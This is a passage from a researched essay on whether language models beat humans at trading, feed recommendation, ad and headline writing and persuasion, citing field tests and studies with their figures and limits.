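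One explanation is that the skills people reward in a chatbot don't help with trading. Another is that returns over 50 days are mostly luck, so they would hardly correlate with anything even if the better models were better traders. Yu and colleagues' results fit the second explanation, because success on shares didn't predict success on Polymarket either. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket.

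When Yu and colleagues replaced each day's portfolio with one from several days earlier, returns on Polymarket fell by about two percentage points, so the models weren't simply guessing, at least in that market. For shares, a two-day delay made almost no difference.

### Results from newer models

Most of the models in these contests date from 2025 or early 2026, so the results may understate what current models can do. There is little evidence on newer models. Wang's backtest includes one run of Claude Haiku 5.5, whose training data ended in June 2026. It gained 2.4% between January and November 2026, while the S&P 500 fund gained 12.1% and a simple rule that followed price trends gained 19.0%. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so this run is weak evidence about how the company's strongest models would perform.

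*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more encouraging result. In its system, language models report on company news and the economy, and rules based on recent price trends help construct the portfolio. Trading with simulated money, the system gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%.

The account's gain doesn't show that language models can trade, because the account ran on the system's fixed fallback rules. It also fell further from its peak than the index fund did. In Jia and colleagues' tests on past data, the versions with language models also beat the index. In one comparison, holding a constant share of cash returned about as much as letting the models' assessments set that share.

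The Kalshi profits described earlier are better evidence that language models can help people make money, because they came from real bets. But they were made by specialised forecasting systems in a small market, where traders face fewer professional rivals than when trading shares in large companies.

### What professional firms delegate

An audited fund with several years of results would be more convincing than any of these contests. Intelligent Alpha runs a fund driven by language models, but the Bloomberg article doesn't include its returns. The firm does publish a test of how well ten models predict company earnings. The models use company accounts, analysts' forecasts and up to ten web searches. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time, the best result so far. Doug Clinton, who runs the firm, says models tend to improve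 with each release. But predicting earnings isn't enough to make money, because the share price may already reflect the expected earnings.

Large firms use language models mostly for work that comes before a trade. Quantitative funds use them to read news, hedge funds to draft memos, and banks to detect fraud. People usually stay involved in trading decisions when real money is at stake. This fits the test results, in which models are better at research than at deciding how much to buy and when to sell.

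None of the live tests had elite human traders compete with the models under equal conditions. The Hyperliquid comparison used ordinary retail traders, and the other tests compared models with each other or with an index. Optiver gave models its interns' exam and a mock assessment designed for its traders six months into the job, but neither involves live trading against the firm's best people. The models' losses are therefore evidence that they trade badly, but not of how much worse they are than the best humans.

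The contest results may also understate what a professional firm could achieve with the same models. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, points out that the contest agents lack private research and trade at worse prices. He expects they would do better inside a leading hedge fund.

Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says that models have never seen the practical methods that secretive trading firms use, because nobody publishes them. He knows of no AI trading bot with a lasting advantage, but expects that anyone who builds one will keep quiet about it. Success is therefore less likely to become public than failure, so the lack of a public example doesn't show whether any firm has succeeded.

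## Choosing what each user sees: recommendation systems

Unlike trading firms, several large platforms publish descriptions of their systems and the results of their A/B tests. Feedback is also fast, so if language models can learn to handle changing, partly hidden tasks, recommendation should be one of the first areas where they succeed.

### How software builds a feed

YouTube has billions of videos, so it can't assess every one whenever somebody opens the app. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, handles more than 400,000 requests a second and has less than half a second to answer each, according to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Platforms therefore usually build a feed in stages:

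1. The software collects candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and items that similar users liked.
2. A model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate.
3. A formula combines the predictions into one score.
4. The software orders the items by score and applies further rules, for example to remove old news.
5. It records what the user does and learns from the result.

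The social network X published the code for its feed in January 2026. *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, from heise online, describes one component that collects posts from accounts the user follows and another, Phoenix, that predicts the user's reactions from past behaviour such as likes, replies, blocks and mutes.

The formula in the third step can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a platform gives a post 1 point for a like, 5 for a reply and −20 if the user mutes its author. Post A has an 8% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.5% chance of a mute, so its expected score is 0.08 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.03. Post B has chances of 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% for the same actions, so it scores 0.065 and goes first. If the company chose to subtract only 5 points for a mute, the same predictions would give A 0.105 and B 0.073, and A would go first.

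### Hidden interests and missing answers

The software records that someone watched six cooking videos, but not whether she wants to learn to cook or was just too tired to look for anything else. It also has no data on how she would have responded to items it didn't show her. If it has never offered her a video about chess, her history contains no evidence of whether she likes chess.

Users' interests and the available items keep changing. A couple planning a wedding will lose interest in wedding videos after the ceremony. Creators upload new videos all day, and an election or a storm can change what millions of people want to read within an hour. The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten retrains its personalisation model every three hours, using only the last 21 days of clicks (Holzleitner, Leitner et al., 2025, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*).

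### Showing an item to learn about it

A platform can fill some gaps in its knowledge by experimenting. Suppose a new video has received 2 clicks in 50 showings (4%), and an older one has received 50 clicks in 1,000 showings (5%). The older video's true rate is probably between 3.8% and 6.5%, but the new one's could be anywhere from 1.1% to 13.5%, so the new video may be better.

Suppose the older video's true click rate is 5%, and that half of new videos have a true rate of 3% and the other half 8%. The new video's two clicks in 50 views fit the lower rate better, so the chance that its true rate is 8% falls from 50% to 36%. Its expected rate is then 0.64 × 3% + 0.36 × 8% = 4.8%. Because this is below 5%, software that always chose the video with the highest expected rate would never show the new one again.

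Showing the new video another 1,000 times would earn about two fewer clicks, on average, than showing the older one. By then the new video would have received roughly 30 or 80 more clicks, so the platform would almost certainly know which kind it was. If it turned out to be an 8% video, it would earn 3,000 more clicks than the older one over the next 100,000 views. The chance of this is 36%, so the average gain is about 1,080 clicks, compared with the two lost during the experiment.

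The experiment may not be worthwhile if the video will soon be out of date. With only 100 views left after the experiment, the average gain would be about one click, which is less than the expected loss from running it. Exploration is therefore harder to justify for breaking news than for a recipe.

Thompson sampling, a common method, keeps a probability distribution over each item's possible click rates. It draws one rate at random from each distribution and shows the item with the highest draw. In this example, it would show the new video 36% of the time at first and adjust that share as clicks came in.

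Real platforms have to balance exploration against other goals. In a seven-day test on Kuaishou's Brazilian service, *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reserved a share of candidates for new videos and for two other purposes. The platform's measure for new videos rose by 2.09%, and time spent in the app rose by 0.37%. However, Holzleitner and colleagues describe an earlier news experiment in which more exploration alone did not bring the expected gains.

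### Editors against algorithms on news sites

The most direct comparison between human editors and a recommendation algorithm comes from a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month. Between December 2017 and May 2018, the experiment in *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) randomly assigned each visit to one of two home pages. Editors ordered all the articles on one page, while an algorithm filled the fourth position on the other, choosing from the roughly 80 articles that editors had already selected for the page.

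Across all visits, the algorithm got 1.1% fewer clicks in that position than the editors. But when Claussen and colleagues compared visits by the same user, the algorithm got about 4% more. People who came only once don't affect this second comparison, and the algorithm had the least data about them.

The amount of personal data made a large difference. Editors did better for users with up to about three earlier visits, and the algorithm did better from about five. For users with 50 earlier visits, the algorithm's choice got 18.5% more clicks than the editors' choice. Further data added little.

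The algorithm also needed recent data. For six days in January 2018, a programming error stopped it from loading new personal data, and it got 11% fewer clicks than the editors. The comparison covers only one week, just after the holidays, but both home pages faced the same news, so it is unusually clear evidence of how quickly data about readers can go out of date.

Editors kept an advantage on days with surprising news, such as developments in Germany's coalition talks or gold medals at the Winter Olympics. They could recognise an important story before many people had clicked on it. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), a university summary of the study, also reports that editors with more experience did better. The published version, by Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024), estimates that the best combination of editors and algorithm could increase clicks by up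 to 13%.

The algorithm's advantage over the editors was scale, not better news judgement. It could choose a different article for every reader, while the editors had to choose one page for everybody. No editor could make millions of separate choices a day, just as no human trader can place as many small bets as the Medallion fund. The algorithm also depended on the editors to choose the 80 articles, and it was a statistical method from 2010, not a language model.

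Holzleitner and colleagues tested a more cautious mixture at Aftenposten on about 58,000 subscribers over 34 days from November 2023. Editors chose the first four articles and a few others. One group saw the rest ranked by popularity, recency and past click rates. The other group saw them ranked by a score in which a prediction of each reader's interests counted for 20%.

Readers with the personalised ranking clicked on 60.1% of the articles they saw, compared with 52.4% in the other group. This is a relative increase of 14.6%, but clicks per reader rose by only 1.2%. Most of the improvement came from readers scrolling past fewer articles. They may have found what they wanted sooner, as Holzleitner and colleagues believe, but readers also stop scrolling when they lose interest.

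A higher click rate on recommended items can also mean fewer clicks on other items. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2010 Google News test in which a new method increased clicks on recommendations by 30% without increasing clicks on the site overall. But people visited 14% more often, so the method may still have made the site more useful to them.

Language models can also imitate editors' judgement instead of predicting readers' clicks. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) compared models' ratings of news articles with those of 30 experienced editors and found that the models could replicate editorial decisions, particularly when ranking articles by public-service values. This task is closer to an editor's real skill, but because the editors' ratings were the standard, the study could not show a model outperforming them.

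### Three uses of language-model methods

A platform can use a language model to describe items and users, then give these descriptions to a conventional recommendation system as one of its inputs. From a video's transcript, for example, the model might write that the video explains how to repair a bicycle without special tools. Holzleitner and colleagues report that Huawei tested such a system on its news and music services. The test system stored the model's knowledge in a compact form so that the conventional system could still respond quickly. It found 7% more of the relevant items than the existing system.

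Descriptions are most useful when there are few clicks to learn from. In the example above, a platform could use a description of the new video to start with a better estimate than a 50% chance of each click rate, and would then need fewer experiments.

A language model can also rank items directly. The simplest way is to give it a user's history and a list of candidates to put in order. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that general models used this way do worse than specialised systems even on small public datasets, because they haven't learned from the platform's users or items. They are also often too slow for a large service.

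*MetaStrategy* (2026) avoids some of this delay by using a small language model (0.8 billion parameters) to write ranking strategies that the platform's software then runs. In a seven-day test in July 2026, adding these strategies to the existing ones increased clicks by 2.1% and the value of transactions by 2.8%, but the number of transactions didn't change significantly. This approach resembles having a language model write a trading program, though people still chose the goals and the rules.

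In the third approach, a model generates the next item the way a language model generates the next word. The platform first gives every video a short sequence of codes, from general to specific. The first code might correspond to sport, the second to football and the third to goalkeeping, although software chooses the groups and they rarely match such clear topics. Kuaishou uses three codes with 8,192 possible values each, which allows about 550 billion combinations.

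The model reads the codes of the videos someone has watched and predicts the next sequence, one code at a time:

P(video) = P(code 1) × P(code 2 | code 1) × P(code 3 | codes 1 and 2)

where each probability also depends on the user's history. If the three probabilities are 20%, 30% and 50%, the video has a 3% chance. The software keeps several of the most likely sequences and looks up the videos they refer to. Since similar videos share codes, the model can recommend a new one before anybody has watched it.

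Sometimes the codes a model generates don't match any video. At YouTube, this happened less than 5% of the time after training. At Kuaishou, reinforcement learning initially caused more than half of the generated codes to match nothing. Engineers then added a reward for codes that matched a video, which raised the share that matched to 95%.

### Production tests in 2025 and 2026

YouTube and Kuaishou run systems that generate items in this way. *PLUM* describes YouTube's system, which supplies candidates for later stages to rank. Kuaishou's OneRec can replace the separate stages with one model, and *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes its successor. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) presents Meta's ULTRA-HSTU, which runs on a video service with billions of users. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026)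 tested HERO, a generative system, on the home page of 1688, Alibaba's wholesale site.

| System | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PLUM, YouTube long videos | Existing model, given as many extra candidates | Views +0.80%, satisfaction +0.06% |
| PLUM, YouTube Shorts | Existing model, given as many extra candidates | Views +0.39%, satisfaction +0.39% |
| OneRec, Kuaishou's two main apps | Multi-stage system | Time in app +0.54% and +1.24% |
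| OneRec-V2, the same two apps | OneRec | Time in app +0.47% and +0.74% |
| ULTRA-HSTU, Meta | Previous HSTU model | Viewing measure +4.1%, top-line measures +0.22% and +0.04% |
| HERO, 1688 | Traditional recommender | Value of sales +25.3% |
| HERO, 1688 | Existing generative recommender | Value of sales +3.4% |

Most of these gains are small in percentage terms, but Kuaishou has about 400 million daily users and considers a 0.1% increase in time spent in the app statistically significant. Platforms have less reason to publish failures than successes. The tests also lasted only from a week to a month, so they can't show whether users stayed happier for a year.

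HERO's gain depended heavily on the system it was compared with. It was 25.3% over an older type of system, which may differ from HERO in many other ways, but only 3.4% over a generative system already in use, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8% to 6.1%.

On its own, OneRec's generative model matched the old system on time spent in the app but drew fewer likes, follows and comments. The improvement came when a second model predicted how users would respond to the generated videos and chose among them, so generating videos didn't remove the need for that prediction.

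Another company's engineers had not yet put their generative models into use and were still working on performance trade-offs, according to *TransX Technical Report* (2026). Their other models did well in live tests, and one increased the click rate by 6.0% and daily users by 0.26%.

X has published code, but neither heise online nor PPC Land reports test results for the new feed. When Elon Musk, who owns X, announced the release, he called the algorithm "dumb" and said it needed massive improvements.

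### Speed and cost

Large models are expensive to run each time a user swipes, which could have kept platforms from using them. The published training figures are encouraging. PLUM uses much more computation per training example than YouTube's older model, but it learns from about 250 million examples a day instead of several billion, so its total training takes less than 55% as much computation.

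Kuaishou says that OneRec costs 10.6% as much to run as the old multi-stage system, which used more than half of its serving resources for communication and storage. OneRec-V2 cut computation by 94% compared with the first version at the same model size. These savings come from better engineering of specialised systems, so they don't show that a general chatbot could choose videos as cheaply.

*OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a "fast-slow thinking" system at Kuaishou, in which OneReason recommends items through a slower pipeline and also improves the output of the real-time OneRec. In a ten-day test on part of Kuaishou's local-services business, the combination increased revenue, and the company reports a return of more than five times the computing cost.

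Larger models may bring further gains. Kuaishou found that prediction errors fell smoothly as it enlarged OneRec-V2 from 0.1 billion to 8 billion parameters, though the version it put online has 1 billion. At YouTube, a model that used 3 billion parameters at a time didn't beat one that used 900 million, but the larger model was trained on less than half as much data.

### Which systems are language models?

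The forecast is about language models, but most of these systems share only their architecture. Modern language models use transformers, neural networks that are good at finding patterns in sequences. A platform can train a transformer on sequences of clicks without teaching it any language.

Meta's HSTU, for example, is a variant of the transformer that predicts users' actions, such as which item they will choose and how they will engage with it (*Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, 2024). HSTU doesn't produce text and couldn't explain a recommendation or follow a written instruction.

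OneRec is also a specialised algorithm. Its developers wrote in 2025 that they had not yet integrated it with large language models, although they used a model that processes text and images to help describe the videos. It is less clear whether X's feed draws on a language model. PPC Land reports that the feed uses a transformer architecture taken from Grok-1, xAI's language model, but it could do so without using anything Grok-1 learned from text.

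PLUM is much closer to a language model. YouTube started with Gemini 1.5 and trained it further on viewing histories and text about videos. The model could still write text after this stage. YouTube then trained it to recommend. He et al. measured how much the original language training helped by checking how often the next video a user watched was among the model's top ten predictions.

| Starting point | Without the extra training on YouTube data | With the extra training |
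|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 19% | 27% |
| Gemini | 23% | 28% |

Starting with Gemini gave an advantage of only one percentage point once the model had learned from YouTube's own data. Learning about viewers and videos mattered much more than learning language. A newer Gemini might help more, since this one dates from 2024.

These results show that models with a language model's architecture, and sometimes its training, can improve on recommendation systems that large companies had refined for years. But none of the new models is an agent that runs a content business. Engineers decided what PLUM and OneRec should maximise, which data to use and when to replace them, so by the standard applied earlier to trading programs, most of the credit for their success belongs to those engineers.

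### Engagement and what users value

These systems mostly predict engagement, which includes clicks, likes and viewing time. As with the misleading titles described earlier, engagement can rise even when people are getting less of what they value on reflection.

A recommender can improve on one measure of engagement and get worse on another. PLUM's recommendations of long videos got 42% more clicks per showing than the older model's, and viewers watched a 32% larger fraction of each video, but they spent 28% less time per view. PLUM was probably choosing shorter videos. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether viewers wanted a quick answer or a film for the evening.

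Kuaishou's engineers found a similar conflict when they trained OneRec to increase the view-through rate, a measure related to viewing time. In one setting, the training raised time in the app from 0.10% below the old system's level to 0.39% above it, but lowered the number of videos viewed from 4.2% below the old level to 9.9% below. When the engineers used a broader measure of users' preferences as the reward, time in the app and videos viewed both rose.

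OneRec also showed more videos from content farms, which mostly repackage other people's clips. These videos attracted enough attention that training didn't discourage the model from showing them. The engineers set a limit and reduced the reward for videos beyond it, which cut the exposure of content-farm videos by 9.6% without reducing viewing time. Training on viewing time alone wouldn't have led the system to show fewer of these videos, since viewing time barely changed.

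Personalisation may also narrow what people read. Claussen and colleagues found that users who received algorithmic recommendations read fewer kinds of news, and that the effect grew over time. At Aftenposten, clicks became slightly more evenly spread across the newspaper's sections. Both findings can be true because each reader may concentrate on fewer subjects while different readers choose different ones.

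Recommending better content doesn't always reduce engagement. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a large Japanese test from 2021 that limited recommendations to high-quality articles. Clicks and sales both rose. Low-quality articles had often attracted clicks in the past, but readers were less likely to finish them.

The most direct way to learn what people value is to ask them. In *News Customization with AI* (2025), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues ran field experiments with an app that let readers choose how complex or opinionated an article should be, without changing the event it covered. Readers got news closer to their stated preferences and were more satisfied. Most wanted more facts and less opinion, and this preference persisted over time.

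Chopra and colleagues argue that news outlets fail to meet this demand because they compete for engagement rather than satisfaction. Language models could have an advantage because they can act on a request such as "less opinion, more background", which a system trained only on clicks can't interpret. But people don't always want what they ask for, and a platform paid by advertisers may earn more by showing them what they'll watch than what they say they want.

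## Choosing what to publish and advertise

A platform chooses among existing items, while publishers, creators and advertisers have to decide what to make, whom to aim it at, when to release it and how much to spend. They can't see how the platform will rank their work or what their rivals are planning.

Suppose a charity has $5,000 to advertise a fun run, and pays $10 for every thousand views. If 2% of viewers click and 2% of those sign up, the ads bring about 10,000 clicks but only 200 runners. The charity divides the budget equally between four versions of the text, one of which viewers are 20% more likely to click on than the others. On average, each ordinary version would bring 2,500 clicks and 50 runners, and the better one 3,000 clicks and 60 runners.

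The gap in clicks is almost seven times its standard error, so she will notice it. The gap in runners is slightly smaller than its standard error, so she could easily conclude that the wrong text brings in more runners. An advertiser learns little from one campaign about the result she cares about, but the platform can learn from every advertiser's campaigns at once.

### Training a model on advertising results

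Meta offers advertisers on Facebook a tool that rewrites their text. The advertiser types a message, and a language model suggests variations, which she can use, edit or ignore. The tool's first models learned to imitate curated examples of rewritten advertisements. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta then trained a model called AdLlama on past clicks:

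1. The researchers found old advertisements that had run with several human-written texts but the same picture and target audience. They paired the texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as the better of the two.
2. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a program that gives any text a score. The gap between two scores implies a probability that the first text is better: 1 ÷ (1 + e^−gap). Scores of 1.2 and 0.4, for example, imply 69%. Training adjusts the scores so that the real winners get high probabilities.
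3. The language model wrote new advertisements, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring text more likely.

The third step also included two penalties. One kept the model close to its earlier way of writing, which made it harder to earn high scores with strange text that the reward model overrated. The other discouraged long advertisements, because the model tended to write too much.

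The field test ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers. Meta randomly gave each one either AdLlama or the latest imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The increase was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 13%.

The test compared AdLlama with an earlier language model, so it doesn't show how AdLlama compares with the best or even average human copywriters. Better writing may not explain the whole gain, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations. That gave Meta's delivery system, which favours whichever variation performs best, more to choose from.

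Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal, the same problem the charity has with runners. They trained AdLlama only once, on old results. A model that kept learning from the results of its own advertisements could follow changes in taste and try new styles. Even so, a small model from 2023 (AdLlama has 7 billion parameters) improved measurably at a commercial writing task by learning from outcomes.

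### Predicting the winning headline

Upworthy, an American publisher, tested several headlines for each article between 2013 and 2015 and later released the results. In one test, 0.56% of the people who saw "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" clicked on it, compared with 1.24% for a headline that presented Yoko Ono as the city's only defence against gas fracking.

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) tested whether language models could pick the winning headline in each test. GPT-4 was right 38% to 40% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Llama 3 reached 46.9% after training on click rates from about 12,000 other tests. A linear regression on numerical summaries of the headlines did almost as well, at 46.3%.

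People may be no better at picking the headline that will get more clicks. When Ye and colleagues showed survey respondents pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates, the respondents did not do significantly better than guessing. But the respondents were ordinary readers, and the models chose only among headlines that Upworthy's editors had already picked as the most promising.

Some wrong answers are unavoidable because an average entry in the archive had about 3,600 views and 54 clicks. With so few clicks, a headline that is really 10% better than its rival will lose about 30% of the time.

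Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, removed most of this luck by using only pairs with a statistically clear winner. They trained models on tests from before October 2014 and scored them on 2,892 pairs from the following seven months.

| Method | Winners picked correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training on clicks | 53.7% |
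| Simple model based on word counts | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without training on clicks | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 82.7% to 87.4%, depending on the method |

A leading model from September 2026 was barely better than counting words, and a tiny model trained on clicks easily beat it. Putting examples in the prompt did not work as well as training, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked only 71.2% of winners even with the ten most similar pairs from the training data, and their results, in its prompt.

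The models made mistakes in predicting what readers click on. The untrained Qwen3-8B favoured headlines with question marks, which tended to lose. Opus 5.5 predicted that these headlines would lose, but less often than they did. The models' answers may reflect what people have written about good headlines more than how readers behave.

The high scores also depend on leaving out the close contests. When the trained Qwen3-8B chose among all the headlines in a test, its best version picked the winner 47% of the time. Ye and colleagues' Llama 3 did about as well in 2024, though on a somewhat different set of tests. The training data also ended just before the test period, so these results don't show how well a model performs when tastes change over several years.

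Results varied for other kinds of behaviour. Jung and An also had models predict which of two new short videos would get more likes per view. Given still frames, a trained Qwen3-8B was right 78% of the time and an untrained Sonnet 58%. When predicting how long people would watch a video, the trained model was right only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Such a model could therefore give a creator useful advice on titles, but not much help in keeping viewers to the end.

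A publisher could ask a model to play a varied audience instead of giving its own view. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten invented readers with one "generic reader", using the same number of ratings from both. On 188 Upworthy tests with clear winners, GPT-4.1 found the best headline 61.7% of the time as the generic reader and 42.0% as the panel. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed a similar gap. A less rigorous comparison on Reddit posts favoured the panel, so personas may not always hurt accuracy. But one model playing ten characters doesn't add the separate knowledge that ten real people would.

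### AI-made and human-made advertisements

Most field comparisons of AI and human work concern pictures, and the AI-made ones come from image generators rather than language models. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) covers advertisements that the company Taboola placed on news sites in summer 2023. Ads with AI-made images had a click rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for ads with human-made images.

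AI images may have led only because they were more common in campaigns that attract many clicks anyway. When Exner and colleagues compared only images that started on the same day in the same campaign, the lead disappeared, and the AI images did about 7% worse (95% confidence interval from 19% worse to 6% better). AI images that people took for human work did significantly better than human-made ones, but AI images that looked artificial did not.

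Taboola offers the AI tool and commissioned the research, according to AdNews' *Study* (2026). Taboola's software also selects who sees each ad, so even the matched comparison measures the combined effect of the picture and its audience.

Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura built a system that learns from results. It combines an image generator with two neural networks that predict how well a picture will perform and whether it suits the brand. On Instagram, the system's pictures for an outdoor-activities company had an average click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026).

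This is a large win over a single designer, who was not necessarily among the best. Eighteen months later the company tested the system again without retraining it. The AI pictures still beat the company's current human-made campaign, by 3.38% to 3.24%, but their relative lead had shrunk from 51% to 4%. INFORMS presents the second win as proof that what the system learned had lasted. The lead may have shrunk because the system's knowledge had gone out of date, or because the second set of human designs was better.

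Viewers may also be less likely to click on an advertisement if they know AI made it. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes a study that compared experts' designs with AI-modified and fully AI-generated ones. In its field test, advertisements labelled as AI-made had a click rate about 31.5% lower than unlabelled human ones, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If platforms or governments require such labels, a model could write and design better advertisements than people and still get fewer clicks.

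Giving people an AI partner has not clearly raised clicks either. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people working with AI wrote better advertising text than human teams did, and the better text raised the click rate by an estimated 1%. But the overall difference in click rate between the two groups' advertisements was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

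Language models have done much better against skilled humans in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to.

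The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models, from 2025 and 2026, included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated subject.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
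|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's ability in the first two experiments, and the best person was four points below the AI. This comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to testing models against the best individuals.

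In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After each conversation, the participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These results are some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They don't refute it, because people gave up very little by changing an opinion or giving away part of a £1 bonus.

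The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

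### From a conversation to an audience

A headline or an advertisement can't fit 37 claims, so the AI's main advantage in conversation would largely disappear there. The participants were also paid to take part, and their conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a publisher has to get people's attention before it can persuade them.

Suppose an AI sends messages to strangers and 2 in 100 agree to talk, while a street canvasser stops 10 in 100. If each conversation raised donations as much as it did in the experiment, the AI would raise 43 pence per hundred people approached and the canvasser 66 pence. The AI could still raise more in total, since it can approach far more people at the same cost. But it would need access to those people, and platforms and phone companies try to block unwanted messages.

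Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than how persuasive it is. Among people they contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. An organisation that wants lasting influence would have to reach the same people repeatedly.

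### Running a whole campaign

No language model in these trials ran an account, a campaign or a publication from week to week, and no trial compared a model with leading copywriters, editors or advertising managers. Advertisers on Meta set the budget and approved every text, and Upworthy's editors wrote the headlines that the models ranked.

The system that *LOLA* is named after also shifts readers towards the better headlines as clicks come in. It treats a language model's predicted click rate as if it came from earlier views. If the model predicts a rate of 1%, for example, the system might start with 10 clicks from 1,000 imaginary views. After 500 real views with 10 clicks, its estimate would be about 20 ÷ 1,500 = 1.3%. After 10,000 real views with 200 clicks, it would be about 1.9%, and the original prediction would hardly matter.

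Ye and colleagues tested this by simulation on the Upworthy data. When an article had few views, both their combined system and the language model alone got 8% to 9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test followed by a switch to the winner. With more views, the language model alone fell behind because it never learned from the results, and the combined system beat both the language model and the A/B test by 4% to 5%.

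So a language model's judgement is most valuable for new, short-lived items such as news stories, because there is little time to test them. But the system only chooses among headlines that people have written, and it assumes that each headline's appeal stays fixed. An agent running a real campaign would also have to notice when an advertisement had lost its appeal or a competitor had copied it, and decide what to make next.

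## Whether an advantage survives competition

A trader can profit from information only until the price reflects it. Suppose a language model correctly estimates that a share is worth 1% more than its price. Each trader who acts on this estimate buys $10,000 of shares and pushes the price up by 0.1%. The first trader gains 1%, the second 0.9% and the tenth 0.1%. The eleventh gains nothing, although her estimate is as accurate as the first trader's. If trading costs 0.3%, the eighth trader only breaks even.

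The last of the four premises is that a model's advantage survives the response of rivals. To satisfy it, the model therefore needs a good forecast and must either act before others reach the same conclusion or have information they lack.

### Why prices cannot reveal everything

Grossman and Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why competition can't remove all the profit from research. If prices reflected everything that anyone could find out, an investor who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price. Nobody would pay for research, so prices wouldn't reflect any. But then anyone who did some research could profit from it, so this situation couldn't last either.

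In their model, prices settle between these extremes. The supply of shares varies at random, so a trader who sees a high price can't tell whether informed traders have good news or shares are just scarce. Traders keep buying information until those who have it do no better, after paying for it, than those who don't. At that point

variance of the return given only the price ÷ variance given the information = e^(2*ac*)

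where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk and *c* is the cost of the information. If 2*ac* is 0.2, people who see only the price face 22% more variance than informed traders. If language models cut the cost of research by 90%, the gap falls to 2%. Cheap research therefore makes prices more accurate and leaves less for any researcher to earn.

Grossman and Stiglitz assume that everyone pays the same for information. Suppose instead that a model can do for $100 the research that costs a human firm $10,000. While the information is worth $10,000 to a trader, the firm breaks even and the model's owner makes $9,900. As more models do the same research, the value of the information falls towards $100, and the human firm has to stop long before the models' owners do.

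Cheaper research may also be less reliable. CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026) warns that AI systems can test vast numbers of patterns and will find many accidental ones. If many models trade on the same accidental pattern, their orders move prices and make it look real for a while. A firm that can recognise accidental patterns would have an advantage, even if every firm can afford the same models.

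### AI traders that see only prices

*The Limits of AI Trading*, by Dou, Goldstein, Li and Yang, analyses a model in which people and AI programs repeatedly trade one asset whose value they don't know, while other traders buy and sell at random. The programs are reinforcement learners, not language models.

Each human receives a private signal equal to the true value plus an error. Some humans use this signal correctly but ignore what they could learn from the price about other people's signals. More sophisticated humans also learn from the price, and the most sophisticated do so perfectly.

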